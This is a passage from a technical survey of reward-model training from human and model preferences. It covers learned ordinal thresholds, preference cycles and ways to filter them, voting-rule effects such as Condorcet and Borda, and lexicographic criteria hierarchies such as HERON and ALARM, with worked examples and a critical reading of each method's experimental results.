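Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers choose all these numbers by hand, without a model of how people pick a grade. Developers who set a margin of 3 for "significantly better" and 1 for "slightly better" assume that the first difference is three times as large as the second, and that each grade means the same thing for every pair.

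The objection is stronger for ordered groups, because nobody has graded the differences. Suppose a new response is ranked between A and B and forms its own group. A is now two groups above B instead of one, so the margin between them doubles, although neither response has changed. The evenly spaced targets in listwise LiRE have the same problem. Adding a fourth group changes the targets from 3, 2 and 1 to 3, 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75.

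Giving every ranked pair the same soft label doesn't solve this. A label of 0.85 sets a target gap of 1.7 between the scores of A and B, B and D, and A and D. The gap between A and D is the sum of the other two, so the three gaps cannot all be 1.7.

### Learning the thresholds instead

Ordinal regression is a standard statistical method for answers that fall into ordered categories, such as star ratings. It assumes that each answer reflects an underlying continuous value, and that thresholds divide the number line into one interval per category. Training fits the thresholds to the data along with the model's other parameters.

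Afsharrad and colleagues apply this method to pairs of responses graded from −3 (significantly worse) to 3 (significantly better), with 0 for roughly equal. The hidden number is the score gap $d$, and six thresholds separate the seven grades. The probability of a grade is

$$P(\text{grade}) = \sigma(\zeta_{\text{upper}} - d) - \sigma(\zeta_{\text{lower}} - d)$$

where the two $\zeta$ values are the thresholds on either side of that grade. Suppose the thresholds are at ±0.5, ±1.5 and ±3. A gap of 0.8 then gives a 21% chance of "equal", 24% of "slightly better", 23% of "better", 10% of "significantly better", and 21% for the three "worse" grades together. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the annotator's actual grade.

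They also test an "all-threshold" loss, which adds a penalty for each threshold that the gap is on the wrong side of. It therefore penalizes mistaking "significantly better" for "slightly worse" more than mistaking it for "better".

As with derived pairs, the model could keep lowering its loss by scaling everything up, in this case the scores and thresholds together. Afsharrad and colleagues prevent this by penalising large thresholds.

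The experiments used three language models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, two datasets of human grades (HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3) and two reward model benchmarks, which makes 12 comparisons with the margin, scaled and soft-label losses. The best version of the method learns symmetric thresholds, so that "better" and "worse" mirror each other. Averaged over the 12 comparisons, it scored about 2 points higher than the margin and scaled losses and about 4 points higher than the soft-label loss. But it beat all three in only seven of the 12, and each result comes from a single random seed. This is encouraging evidence for learned thresholds, but it is too weak to show that they reliably beat a well-chosen heuristic.

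The results for predicting the strength of a preference are clearer. On 448 held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, the model's predicted grade was within one level of the annotator's 72.5% of the time and exactly right 29.7% of the time. Fitting thresholds to the other reward models after training gave at most 48.7% and 16.1%. (The 85% within one level that the paper highlights comes from HelpSteer3 validation data.)

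Two of the paper's other results need more caution:

- When the model ranked a pair wrongly on one benchmark, the average size of the mistaken gap was 0.5, compared with 3.8 for a plain Bradley-Terry model. The penalty on thresholds also keeps all the scores small, so part of that reduction may only reflect a different scale. The number of mistakes fell as well, from 433 to 282, and scale can't explain that.
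- Shifting every training grade up or down by one level barely changed the benchmark scores. A shift like this can turn "slightly better" into "equal" but never into "slightly worse", so it is a mild test. Replacing half the grades with random ones lowered the average on the same benchmark from 84.3% to 75.7%.

Learned thresholds could also help with ties that aren't transitive. With only "better", "equal" and "worse" as answers, the model needs a single threshold, and "equal" means a small gap in score rather than no gap. The simulated annotator described earlier called segments worth 120 and 110 equal, and also 110 and 100, but preferred 120 to 100. A model with a threshold can reproduce all three answers, whereas one trained on groups with tie labels of 0.5 has to pull at least two of those segments towards the same score. This is an inference from the formulas, since Afsharrad and colleagues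 train on separately graded pairs, not ordered groups.

### Rating each output on a fixed scale

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) applies ordered categories to single outputs rather than pairs. Its Ordinal Probabilistic Reward Model gives each response a probability for every rating from 1 to 9. These probabilities come from the language model's own predictions for the digits "1" to "9", so the reward model needs no new scoring layer.

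For a chosen and a rejected response, the model adds up the probability of every combination of ratings in which the chosen one is higher:

$$P(\text{chosen} \succ \text{rejected}) = \sum_{s=1}^{9} P(\text{chosen} = s)\, P(\text{rejected} < s)$$

For example, on a scale of 1 to 3, if the chosen response has probabilities of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 for the three ratings and the rejected one has 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the probability that the chosen response gets the higher rating is $0.3 \times 0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.8 = 0.55$. Ties have a probability of 0.29 but aren't counted in this sum, so training pushes the two distributions apart. After training, the reward is the average rating weighted by probability. The probabilities above would give 2.3 for the chosen response and 1.7 for the rejected one.

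If annotators have also labelled responses as good, normal or bad, the reward model can learn to score them in the ranges 7–9, 4–6 and 1–3 respectively. These ranges are ordered groups with fixed positions, so every good response should outscore every bad one, even when they answer different prompts. Ranking the responses to each prompt separately cannot ensure this.

A simple version counts all combinations of a good rating and a bad rating equally, so rating the chosen response 9 instead of 7 does not improve the loss. The paper therefore widens the region that counts towards the total, so that higher ratings for the chosen response and lower ones for the rejected response improve the loss. Leaving out this change lowered accuracy by 1.0 to 2.9 points on a benchmark of right and wrong answers.

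The 32-billion-parameter version averaged 74.2% across four benchmarks, compared with 71.3% for GPT-4o, the best earlier system in the comparison. Those systems differ in size and training data, so changing only the loss is a better test. Training the same model with the Bradley-Terry loss lowered its accuracy by 1.1 to 2.1 points.

A smaller experiment shows how much the quality labels add. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter models on 31,000 labelled role-play examples, with and without an equal amount of unlabelled general data. The test set had 500 questions with five to ten responses each. The overall score combines accuracy on pairs with how often a model's top and bottom picks were right:

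| Training method | Role-play data only | With general data added |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry | 63.5 | 66.3 |
| Bradley-Terry with a margin | 64.2 | 67.9 |
| Ordinal ratings | 64.3 | 68.1 |
| Ordinal ratings with quality regions | 65.4 | 70.2 |

Without quality regions, the ordinal model scores almost the same as the simple margin, and adding the regions raises its score by 1.1 to 2.1 points. The benefit seems to depend on the quality of the labels. On the four general benchmarks, where an AI system supplied coarse labels and people made only simple corrections, adding regions changed the average by less than one point and slightly lowered it for three of the four model sizes.

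### Weighting and batching the derived pairs

A list of $K$ outputs contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so long lists dominate training if every pair counts equally. An average list in LiRE's simulations has 47 outputs, which make 1,081 pairs. A prompt with nine responses has 36 pairs and one with four has 6, so the first gets six times the influence, although the maximum number of judgments LiRE needs is only about four times as high.

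The usual correction is to divide each prompt's total loss by its number of pairs:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{\binom{K}{2}} \sum_{i \succ j} \log\sigma\big(r(y_i) - r(y_j)\big)$$

Lambert explains that this stops prompts with more responses from dominating the loss. The formula is for a full ranking, and with groups the sum would also include the ties. Weighting every list equally makes sense when the lists have similar lengths, as they do in most language model data. It would be a strange choice for a dataset that mixed LiRE lists with isolated pairs, because a list built from 100 judgments would count no more than a single pair. Weighting each list by the number of judgments used to build it would be a reasonable compromise.

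Pairs from one prompt also overlap, which weighting doesn't fix. In a ranking of nine responses, each response appears in eight pairs. Shuffling all the pairs into one dataset means the model trains on the same response in up to eight separate updates in a single pass. It can then memorise particular responses instead of learning what makes a response good.

Ouyang and colleagues attributed the overfitting of InstructGPT's reward model to the strong correlation between pairs from the same prompt, so they kept those pairs together and had the model learn from the whole ranking in one update. This also saves computation, because the network can score nine responses once each and reuse the scores for all 36 pairs, whereas processing the pairs separately would require 72 scores.

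How many times a reward model can train on the same data without getting worse depends on the setting. Choi and colleagues' control-task models made 300 passes over their data in the main experiments, and both LiRE and the flat model tended to do better with 5,000. When a LiRE list contains more than a thousand pairs, the program can also sample a few outputs at each step and compare only those, as the listwise version does with its ten segments.

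## What happens when the judgments contradict one another?

A reward model that gives each output a single score always ranks outputs transitively, even when its training judgments contradict one another, so ordered groups are not what makes the scores transitive. A method for enforcing consistency can only repair the labels before training or change which labels the model's scores disagree with.

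The smallest contradiction among strict judgments is a preference cycle of three outputs, where annotators prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. No scores can satisfy all three judgments. Under the Bradley-Terry loss, the best fit scores all three outputs equally, for a total loss of 2.08. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 satisfy two judgments, but the third adds 2.13 to the loss, bringing the total to 2.75. A loss that only counted unsatisfied judgments would be lower for 2, 1 and 0 than for equal scores.

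### How one wrong answer spreads through a ranked list

The pairwise judgments used to build a LiRE list never form a cycle, because annotators only compare outputs whose order the earlier judgments haven't settled. Any answer is therefore consistent with the existing order, even a wrong one. A mistake puts an output in the wrong place and can't be detected from the data.

Suppose a list holds seven outputs with no ties, numbered from 1 (worst) to 7 (best), and the annotator has to place output 8, which is better than all of them. The program starts with the middle output, 4, and the annotator mistakenly says that output 8 is worse. The program then searches only the bottom three. Output 8 correctly beats 2 and then 3, so it lands between 3 and 4. It now ranks below 4, 5, 6 and 7, so 4 of the 28 pairs have the wrong label. The annotator gave one of those labels, and the program derived the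 other three. In flat collection, the same mistake would mislabel one pair.

Building this list takes up to 17 judgments, so one mistake is about 6% of the judgments, but it makes 14% of the labels wrong. The number of wrong labels grows with the length of the list, and with 99 outputs already in place, the same mistake would mislabel 50 pairs.

The mistake can also affect where later outputs are placed. From worst to best, the list is now 1, 2, 3, 8, 4, 5, 6, 7. LiRE compares the next output with the lower of the two middle groups, which is the misplaced output 8. If a ninth output belongs between 6 and 7, the annotator correctly says that it is worse than 8, so LiRE searches only the groups below 8 and places it just above 3. The ninth output now ranks below 4, 5 and 6, which adds three wrong pairs without a second mistake by the annotator. LiRE would also compare a tenth output with output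 8 first.

This is a bad case, though, because people rarely confuse the best output with a middling one. If all later answers are correct, a mistake between outputs $k$ places apart mislabels $k$ pairs. A mistake between neighbours therefore costs one pair, just as in flat collection. If neighbours differ by one point on the Bradley-Terry scale, an annotator gets them wrong 27% of the time, but gets outputs four places apart wrong only 1.8% of the time. The expected damage per question is then 0.27 pairs for neighbours and 0.07 for outputs four places apart. Misclicks and misread questions are more dangerous, since they can happen at any distance. (Choi and colleagues tested LiRE with wrong answers added at random, and the section on control tasks covers the results.)

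### Tracing the mistake

The mistake becomes visible only if someone compares two outputs that the list has already ordered. Suppose the annotator correctly prefers output 8 to output 5. The list has 5 above 4, and the annotator earlier put 4 above 8, so the three preferences form a cycle. One of them must be wrong, but we can't tell which from this cycle alone. If the annotator also prefers 8 to 6, there is a second cycle, and the only judgment in both is the wrong one, 4 over 8.

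If the annotator had judged all 28 pairs separately, the wrong judgment would appear in three three-way cycles and each correct one in at most one. The other judgments would also reduce the mistake's effect. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) shows that when every pair has exactly one label, the Bradley-Terry fit ranks outputs by their number of wins. Output 8 would therefore tie with output 7 for the top, with six wins each, instead of landing in the lower half. But judging every pair gives up the entire saving in judgments that the list was meant to provide. Repeating a few comparisons, preferably between outputs far apart in the list, is a compromise that requires fewer judgments.

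Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Voting with the Graph* (earlier titled *Taming the Judge*), use cycles to filter the judgments of language models automatically. Their method, Topological Consensus Rewards (TCR), works on the responses to one prompt:

1. A judge model compares every pair of responses. Each win becomes an arrow from winner to loser, and ties produce no arrow.
2. The program looks for the ranking that agrees with as many arrows as possible. Finding the best one is computationally hard in general, so it uses a shortcut. Unbeaten responses go to the front, responses that beat nothing go to the back, and whenever neither kind remains, the response with the most wins minus losses goes next.
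3. It deletes every arrow that goes against the ranking, which removes all the cycles.
4. Each response's reward is its wins minus its losses among the remaining arrows.

In the eight-output example, with all 28 pairs judged, the best ranking requires deleting only the wrong judgment. The shortcut may do worse because outputs 7 and 8 tie when the program has to choose between them. If it takes 7 first, it also deletes the correct judgment that 8 beats 7.

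The theory behind the filter assumes that each judgment is right with probability $p$, independently of the others. A wrong judgment between responses $d$ places apart then forms about $(d-1)p^2$ cycles with the responses in between. With $p = 0.9$, this gives about 2.4 cycles at a distance of 4 and none for neighbours, because swapping two neighbours produces another consistent ranking. The filter is therefore good at finding large mistakes, which damage a LiRE list most, but poor at finding mistakes between close responses, where people err most often.

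### Does removing cycles help?

Liu, Zhang and colleagues found cycles in 5.0% of sets of four responses judged by GPT-5.2 and in 8.2% of those judged by DeepSeek-V3.2. Random judgments without ties would produce a cycle in 62.5% of such sets. The two judges' rates exclude ties, which helps explain why they are lower than the inconsistency rates Wang and colleagues measured.

To test the filter, they trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 1,000 user queries, with another language model as the judge, and repeated each run five times. The scores below are from Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, with GPT-4.1 grading the answers. The model scored 49.1 before training.

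| Treatment of the judgments | Score (± spread between runs) |
|---|---|
| Keep them all and reward the win rate | 51.6 ± 1.0 |
| Resolve cycles at random | 51.6 ± 0.9 |
| Reverse suspect judgments | 51.0 ± 1.0 |
| Fit scores by least squares (HodgeRank) | 52.5 ± 1.0 |
| Remove suspect judgments (TCR) | 52.9 ± 1.1 |

The gain of 1.3 points over the plain win rate is about twice its standard error. A separate set of runs with the same judge prompt gave a similar gap, 51.8 against 50.6, so the benefit is probably real but small. The 0.4-point lead over HodgeRank is well within the noise. HodgeRank keeps every judgment and finds the scores that fit them best, so most of the benefit may come from considering the comparisons together, and little from deleting any.

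Reversing judgments worked poorly, and Liu, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that cycles come from random uncertainty rather than firm but mistaken beliefs. However, the differences are too small to strongly support either explanation.

A low cycle rate is also a poor measure of a judge's quality. A judge that always preferred the longer response would produce no cycles but would often be wrong. Of four prompts tested for the judge, the one with the fewest cycles (2.3%) had the lowest accuracy (76.8%), and the one with the most cycles (6.7%) had the highest (85.7%). Cautious prompts led to more ties, and ties cannot form cycles under this definition.

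Developers can apply a similar check before training a reward model. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a pipeline in which people and language models label a large preference dataset. When new labels create cycles that contradict a reward model already matched to human judgments, the pipeline corrects them or gives them less weight. In a check of human agreement, the pipeline's labels reached 93% on objective questions and 84% on subjective ones, compared with 81% and 76% for human annotation alone. The pipeline also retrieved similar examples to guide the labelling, so these figures don't isolate the effect of its treatment of cycles.

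### When a cycle is not a mistake

Deleting judgments makes sense if a consistent order lies underneath them, but one careful person can produce a cycle by weighing several criteria. Suppose an annotator prefers whichever response is better on at least two of these three:

| Response | Accuracy | Clarity | Brevity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

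This annotator prefers A to B for accuracy and clarity, B to C for accuracy and brevity, and C to A for clarity and brevity. All three judgments accurately describe the annotator's preferences, so removing any of them would discard correct information.

Disagreement between annotators can make their combined judgments contradictory even when each person is consistent. Suppose a third of annotators rank three responses A, B, C, another third B, C, A, and the rest C, A, B. Two thirds then prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. This is called a Condorcet cycle. Xiao and colleagues cite a result that, with just three annotators, the probability of such a cycle approaches 1 as the number of responses grows.

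A flat reward model trained on all three majority preferences gives the responses equal scores, which at least reflects the deadlock. LiRE would hide the deadlock by producing a ranking that depends on the order in which the responses arrive. If they arrive in the order A, B, C and the majority answers each question, the list has A at the top and C at the bottom, although two thirds of annotators prefer C to A. If they arrive in the order B, C, A, the list has B at the top.

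It is less clear how often human preferences are truly cyclic. In *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) cite psychological evidence of intransitive choices and argue that the problem is worse when preferences come from a diverse population. They also note that Bradley-Terry reward models reach only about 70% accuracy. That is weak evidence for cycles, since ordinary disagreement between annotators, as in InstructGPT's data, also limits accuracy.

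### Models that can represent cycles

A reward model that gives each output a single number can't represent a cycle. One alternative is a preference model, which reads two responses together and predicts which one people would choose. Ye and colleagues trained one alongside a Bradley-Terry model, using the same 8-billion-parameter base model and the same data. The preference model scored 94.8% on reasoning questions, compared with 87.8% for the Bradley-Terry model, and the two were within two points of each other on chat and safety. But each test question was a single pair, so the result doesn't show that representing cycles caused the improvement. Reading both answers side by side may simply make errors easier to spot. A preference model also needs more computation, since comparing every pair among nine responses takes 36 predictions instead of nine scores.

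The General Preference Model avoids that drawback by representing each response as a vector. In the simplest version, each vector is a point on a circle, and the preference between two responses depends on the sine of the angle between them. Three responses spaced 120 degrees apart then form a cycle, in which each beats the next with probability 0.70. But no point on the circle lets a fourth response beat all three, because a response beats only those in the half of the circle to one side of it, and no half contains all three.

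Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, prove that extra dimensions make room for such a response in some cases, but that for any fixed number of dimensions there is a cycle that leaves no room. Their hybrid model therefore adds an ordinary score:

$$s_{ij} = (r_i - r_j) + c_{ij}$$

Here $s_{ij}$ replaces the score difference in the Bradley-Terry formula, and $c_{ij}$ is the cyclic part, computed from the vectors. The cyclic part has a maximum size, so a response with a high enough $r$ ranks above every member of a cycle. This resembles ordered groups, except that members of the lower group can beat one another in a cycle instead of being equal.

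Huang and colleagues tested this arrangement on artificial data, with one dominant response and three in a cycle. Accuracy rose first from about 50% to 75%, as the models learned the dominant response, and then towards 100% as they learned the cycle. A model that gives each response a single score can get at most five of the six pairs among these four responses right, or 83%.

The gains are much smaller on real preference data. On the RewardBench 2 benchmark, the hybrid averaged 57.6% against Bradley-Terry's 55.9% with a 2-billion-parameter model, and 71.0% against 70.1% with an 8-billion-parameter one. With the larger model, a version without one of the constraints on the vectors scored 71.3%, higher than either full version, so the theory doesn't fully explain the gains. The theory also requires the vectors to average zero. In practice they did not, which Huang and colleagues take as a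 sign that the cyclic part may have absorbed some of the ordinary ranking.

Without a single score to maximize, training requires a different goal. Ye and colleagues look for a policy that, apart from the penalty for drift, no other policy beats more than half the time. In a symmetric three-way cycle, that policy produces each of the three responses a third of the time. For feedback on several criteria, *Back to Blackwell* (2026) proposes another goal, which remains well defined even when the preferences on each criterion contain cycles.

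*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* replaces the reward with a repeated random step. From the current response $x$, the procedure moves to a response $y$ with probability proportional to

$$\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{U(x,y)}$$

where $U(x,y)$ is larger the more people prefer $y$ to $x$. The long-run frequency of each response defines the new policy. If $U$ is just a difference between two scores, the score of $x$ cancels out, and a single step gives the ordinary RLHF policy with $\tau = 1$.

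To measure how far preferences depart from this simple case, the paper fits $U$ as closely as possible with a sum of one term for each response and takes the largest remaining error. For the Condorcet cycle with two-thirds majorities, using log-odds for $U$, no such fit reduces the error, which is 0.69. When the error is small, the first step nearly matches RLHF with each response's average preference as its reward, and the second step adds most of the correction for cycles. This suggests that ordinary scores, and therefore ordered groups, lose little information when cycles are weak.

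### Does the reward model follow the majority?

Even when majority preferences contain no cycle, a flat reward model can rank outputs differently from the majority. Suppose three annotators rank three responses in the order A, B, C, from best to worst, and two rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by three votes to two, so it is the Condorcet winner, the option a majority prefers to each alternative.

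Now suppose all five annotators judge every pair and the reward model trains on all 15 judgments. As Xiao and colleagues explain, earlier work showed that the Bradley-Terry fit then ranks responses by Borda count, the sum of each response's vote shares against the others. A gets 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 and B gets 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4, so B receives the highest score.

Their main theorem concerns data in which every pair of responses has exactly one judgment. In that case, if one response wins all its comparisons, the reward model gives it the highest score, and if the judgments form a complete ranking, the model recovers that ranking. They suggest this explains why RLHF works well in practice, since developers rarely pay for two judgments on the same pair.

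The guarantee is weaker than it sounds, because a "majority" here is a single annotator. If a randomly chosen annotator judges each pair in the example, A wins both its comparisons with probability 0.36, B wins both with probability 0.40, and the judgments form a cycle with probability 0.24. The reward model fits the labels, but B is more likely than A to come first in them.

A finished LiRE list without ties meets the theorem's condition because it labels every pair once and contains no cycles. Sparse flat data usually fails it unless each prompt has only two responses. But most labels in a long list are derived, so they can't count as votes. The theorem also doesn't show whether the list agrees with the majority.

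When several annotators judge each pair, Xiao and colleagues propose taking a majority vote first and training on one label per pair. The fitted model then ranks responses by how many opponents they beat (the Copeland rule), which puts A first in the example. They prove that this method always ranks a Condorcet winner first when the annotators have complete rankings. A group-building program could collect several answers to each question before placing an output, which would also protect against the misplacement described earlier. But collecting three answers per question would triple the annotation cost.

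Majority labels also discard the size of the majority. If 60% of annotators prefer one response and 40% prefer the other, the original judgments lead to a score gap of about 0.4, but the majority label is the same as it would be for a unanimous vote. Xiao and colleagues note that a model that produces only the majority's choice ignores the other 40%.

### Why scores may not be comparable across prompts

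Judgments can agree perfectly and still leave part of the scores undetermined. Language model annotators usually compare responses to the same prompt, so the loss depends only on differences within each prompt. One can therefore add any constant $c(x)$ to all the scores for prompt $x$:

$$r'(x,y) = r(x,y) + c(x)$$

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that adding the same constant to the scores of all responses to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged, so a score doesn't measure how good a response is in absolute terms. A dataset with 33,000 prompts leaves 33,000 of these constants undetermined, one for each prompt. Ouyang and colleagues' shift of the zero point fixes only one constant for the whole model.

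Suppose the responses to one prompt score 2.1 and 0.9, and the responses to another score 5.0 and 4.2. The judgments don't show whether the worst response to the second prompt is better than the best response to the first. A neural network tends to give similar texts similar scores, so the difference in score level between prompts won't be arbitrary in practice, but no judgment directly corrects it. Separate LiRE lists have the same problem, although it is probably milder in control tasks, where segments in different lists come from the same task.

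The missing constants don't affect which response to a prompt is best. They also cancel out of the policy that maximises the penalised objective, because its probabilities for each prompt must sum to 1. They matter when someone compares scores between prompts, for example to remove every training example that scores below a fixed threshold, or to require that all good responses in a dataset outscore all bad ones.

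One way to set the constants is to use fixed rating ranges, like those in the ordinal reward model described earlier. Another is to compare responses to different prompts. Sun and colleagues note that the Bradley-Terry model permits this (the section on language models covers their experiments). In principle, linking 33,000 prompts takes at least 32,999 such comparisons. For each one, the annotator must judge which response does better at its own task, which may be harder than choosing the better of two answers to the same prompt.

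## Can the hierarchy rank criteria or parts of a task instead of outputs?

With LiRE and SeqRank, people have to compare outputs before a program can rank them. If people can agree on which criteria matter most, and a program can measure each criterion, the program can compare the outputs itself. People then rank a handful of criteria once instead of judging many pairs of outputs.

### Lexicographic comparison

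The simplest rule of this kind is lexicographic comparison. It compares two outputs on the most important criterion and moves on to the next one only if they tie, just as a dictionary orders words by their second letter only when their first letters match.

Ranking the criteria creates ordered groups of answers. Suppose a program checks eight answers to a maths problem and finds three correct. If correctness comes first, every correct answer ranks above every incorrect one, so eight checks yield 15 ranked pairs. A second criterion can split either group further, but it can't move an answer from one group to the other. The order is transitive as long as each criterion sorts answers into fixed categories.

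A single score can represent such an order. Suppose annotators grade responses from 0 to 4 on correctness, helpfulness and coherence, in that order of priority. The grades can be read as the digits of a score, so 4, 0 and 1 become 401, which ranks above the 344 given by grades of 3, 4 and 4. A lexicographic rule over categories is therefore a weighted sum with weights that are far enough apart, here 100, 10 and 1.

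No single score can reproduce a lexicographic ranking over continuous criteria, a classic result in economics. Each value of the first criterion would need its own separate range of scores to leave room for the second. Each range would contain a different fraction, but a continuous criterion has more values than there are fractions. A reward model could still fit any finite set of lexicographic labels.

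### HERON: ranking the signals

Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Hierarchical Preference Design*, apply the idea to tasks that already produce several measurements, such as queue length and waiting time at traffic lights. Engineers usually combine these into a weighted sum and tune the weights by trial and error. The method, HERON, needs only an expert's ranking of the signals. It labels a pair of outputs with a decision tree:

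1. The program compares the two outputs on the most important signal. If they differ by more than a set margin, the better one wins.
2. If they don't, the program moves to the next signal, which has its own margin.
3. If no signal separates the outputs, the program discards the pair.

The default margin is one standard deviation of the signal. If a signal is roughly normally distributed, two random outputs differ by more than that about 48% of the time, so the top signal decides about half the pairs and leaves the rest to the lower-ranked signals. HERON then trains an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model on the labels.

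In a traffic simulation with six signals, policies trained with HERON beat those trained on tuned weighted sums and those trained directly on the benchmark reward used to evaluate them all. Because the benchmark reward defines the goal, HERON's advantage over policies trained on it must come from a reward that is easier to learn from. Bukharin and colleagues suggest that a weighted sum can hide a large change in one signal. Automatic tuning of the weights also produced good policies, but it took 5 to 15 times as many tuning rounds as HERON.

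The results for writing code are closer. HERON solved 10.19% of problems within 50 attempts, compared with 9.81% for the best earlier method, and the two were almost level with one attempt. HERON also needed some hand-tuning, in which the researchers multiplied the learned reward by a factor that depended on whether a program passed its tests, failed a test or produced an error.

The language model experiment used responses that people had graded on five qualities, ranked in the order correctness, helpfulness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Averaged over four automated judges, the HERON model beat its starting model 64.6% of the time. The rate for models trained on weighted sums was 57.1% with decaying weights and 56.1% with equal weights. However, the HERON model was trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which fits the policy to preference pairs without a separate reward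 model, while the other two were trained with a reinforcement learning algorithm. The comparison therefore can't separate the effect of the hierarchy from that of DPO.

HERON suits tasks where several signals are easy to obtain and someone can rank them. Bukharin and colleagues don't present it as a general solution. On four simulated robots whose signals had no clear ranking, it matched or beat the weighted sum. On one of them, however, it reached only 0.62 of the maximum reward, compared with 0.94 for training on the true reward.

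### ALARM: a threshold before the details count

Lai, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *ALARM*, put overall quality first. A general reward model scores each response, and a more specific reward, for example for factual accuracy, counts only if the general score $h$ reaches a threshold $t$. With one specific score $a$ per response, the rule is

$$R = \begin{cases} h & \text{if } h < t \\ h + \sigma(a) & \text{if } h \ge t \end{cases}$$

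The logistic function $\sigma$ keeps the added reward positive, so the responses form two ordered groups, with every response above the threshold ranked higher than every response below it. In the question-answering experiment, the threshold was 0.6, and about 30% of the starting model's responses exceeded it.

A response with a general score of 0.5 and a factuality score of 2 is below the threshold, so its reward stays at 0.5. Above the threshold, a response with a general score of 1.0 and a factuality score of −1 gets 1.27, while one with scores of 0.7 and 2 gets 1.58. Better factuality can therefore make up for lower general quality among responses above the threshold, and general quality has strict priority only between responses below the threshold and those above it.

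Lai and colleagues choose the specific reward by checking how often each candidate ranks two responses differently from the general reward. For question answering, factuality did so less often than relevance, completeness or length. This method reduces conflict between the two rewards, but it also favours a criterion that adds little new information.

With GPT-3.5 as the judge and three training runs per method, the hierarchical reward had an average win rate of 54.1% against the other methods, compared with 49.4% for a plain weighted sum. In direct comparisons, the hierarchical reward won 59.1% of the time against the general reward alone but only 49.2% against the factuality reward alone. It won 54.0% of the time against the weighted sum, but this varied by about 6 points between runs. On translation, its lead over the weighted sum was 2 points, with a spread of 3. These experiments don't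 clearly show that the threshold itself helps.

### Four criteria for legal answers

In *Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention*, Franzone, Noël and colleagues (2026) use a longer list of criteria to train models that judge legal answers. They started with 100 expert-written questions on criminal law in Victoria, Australia. Each question came with six sets of retrieved passages, three with the answer and three without. Four language models answered every version, giving 2,400 responses, which another language model labelled.

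If the passages contain the answer, the rule compares two responses in this order:

1. Answer behaviour: attempting an answer beats declining to give one.
2. Faithfulness: an answer that the passages fully support beats one with weaker support.
3. Correctness: a correct answer beats an incorrect one.
4. Completeness: an answer with the essential conditions and exceptions beats one that leaves them out.

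If the passages don't contain the answer, only the first criterion applies, and it is reversed, so declining beats attempting.

The researchers discarded 2,380 of the 3,600 comparisons because they were ties. Answer behaviour decided 957 of the remaining 1,220 pairs, faithfulness 169, correctness 56 and completeness 38. In practice, then, a model trained with the four-level hierarchy mostly learns when to answer. The labels seem fairly stable, since repeating the process with three other judge models reversed only 1.2% of the pairs.

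The top criterion also introduced a length imbalance. The preferred response averaged 12 tokens and the rejected one 104 when declining was right, while the preferred response was the longer one when answering was right. DPO training on these pairs raised Ministral-8B's accuracy only from 59.3% to 61.9%. After the researchers rewrote responses to make their lengths more similar, accuracy after training reached 81.8%, and adding 1,600 pairs from outside law raised it to 84.9%.

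The test pairs had gone through the same rewriting, so some of that gain may come from learning its style. But accuracy on yes-or-no questions about US housing law also rose, from 54.2% to 70.4%, which suggests that the model learned something more general. The lower levels of the hierarchy remain almost untested, since correctness and completeness each decided only seven of the 280 legal evaluation pairs. The experiments also vary the training pairs while keeping the rule fixed, so they don't show whether this order of criteria works better than a weighted sum.

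### Correctness, then length, then reward

The hierarchical re-ranking in *From Absolute to Relative* is for tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the final answer. For each prompt, the policy generates a set of responses, and the method sorts them by three criteria:

1. Correct responses come before incorrect ones.
2. Among correct responses, shorter ones come first. The method divides length into bins and treats all lengths within a bin as equal.
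3. Within a bin, the reward model's ranking decides. It also orders the incorrect responses.

With bins of 200 tokens, four responses would rank like this:

| Rank | Correct? | Length in tokens | Length bin | Reward score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes | 180 | first | 5 |
| 2 | yes | 150 | first | 2 |
| 3 | yes | 450 | third | 9 |
| 4 | no | any | none | 10 |

Ranking by the reward model alone would have produced almost the opposite order. The wrong answer has the highest score but ranks last. The 450-token answer has the highest score of the correct answers but ranks below the others because it is longer. The score decides only the order of the two shortest answers, which fall in the same length bin.

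The experiments used much wider bins of 2,048 tokens. On mathematics, an 8-billion-parameter model trained with the full method averaged 65.9%, compared with 62.9% for GRPO, a standard algorithm that rewards a response for scoring above the average of its set. Its responses were also shorter, at about 5,000 tokens instead of 6,600. (The next section explains how ranks become rewards.)

That comparison changes several things at once. A separate test on a 1.5-billion-parameter model removed one sorting criterion at a time:

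| Sorting rule | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| All three criteria | 47.1% | 6,013 |
| Without correctness | 45.7% | 5,720 |
| Without length | 47.2% | 6,317 |

The correctness criterion adds 1.4 points. Sorting by length shortens responses by about 5% and leaves average accuracy nearly unchanged. Without the length criterion, accuracy was slightly higher on five of the six benchmarks and 2.3 points lower on the sixth.

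The third criterion uses a Ranking Reward Model, which takes several responses together and predicts their order instead of scoring each one separately. In the experiments it took four at a time, so there were 24 possible orders. Its training data also follow a hierarchy, in which verified correct responses rank above incorrect ones and an ordinary reward model orders the responses within each group. If that model scores an incorrect response above a correct one, the researchers discard its scores and use a stronger language model to rank the responses.

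On a writing benchmark, a policy trained with the Ranking Reward Model scored 81.3, compared with 74.7 when the ranks came from the better of two ordinary reward models. The gain probably comes from the reward model and its training data. It can't come from sorting by correctness, because the writing tasks have no verifiable answers.

### What strict priority rules out

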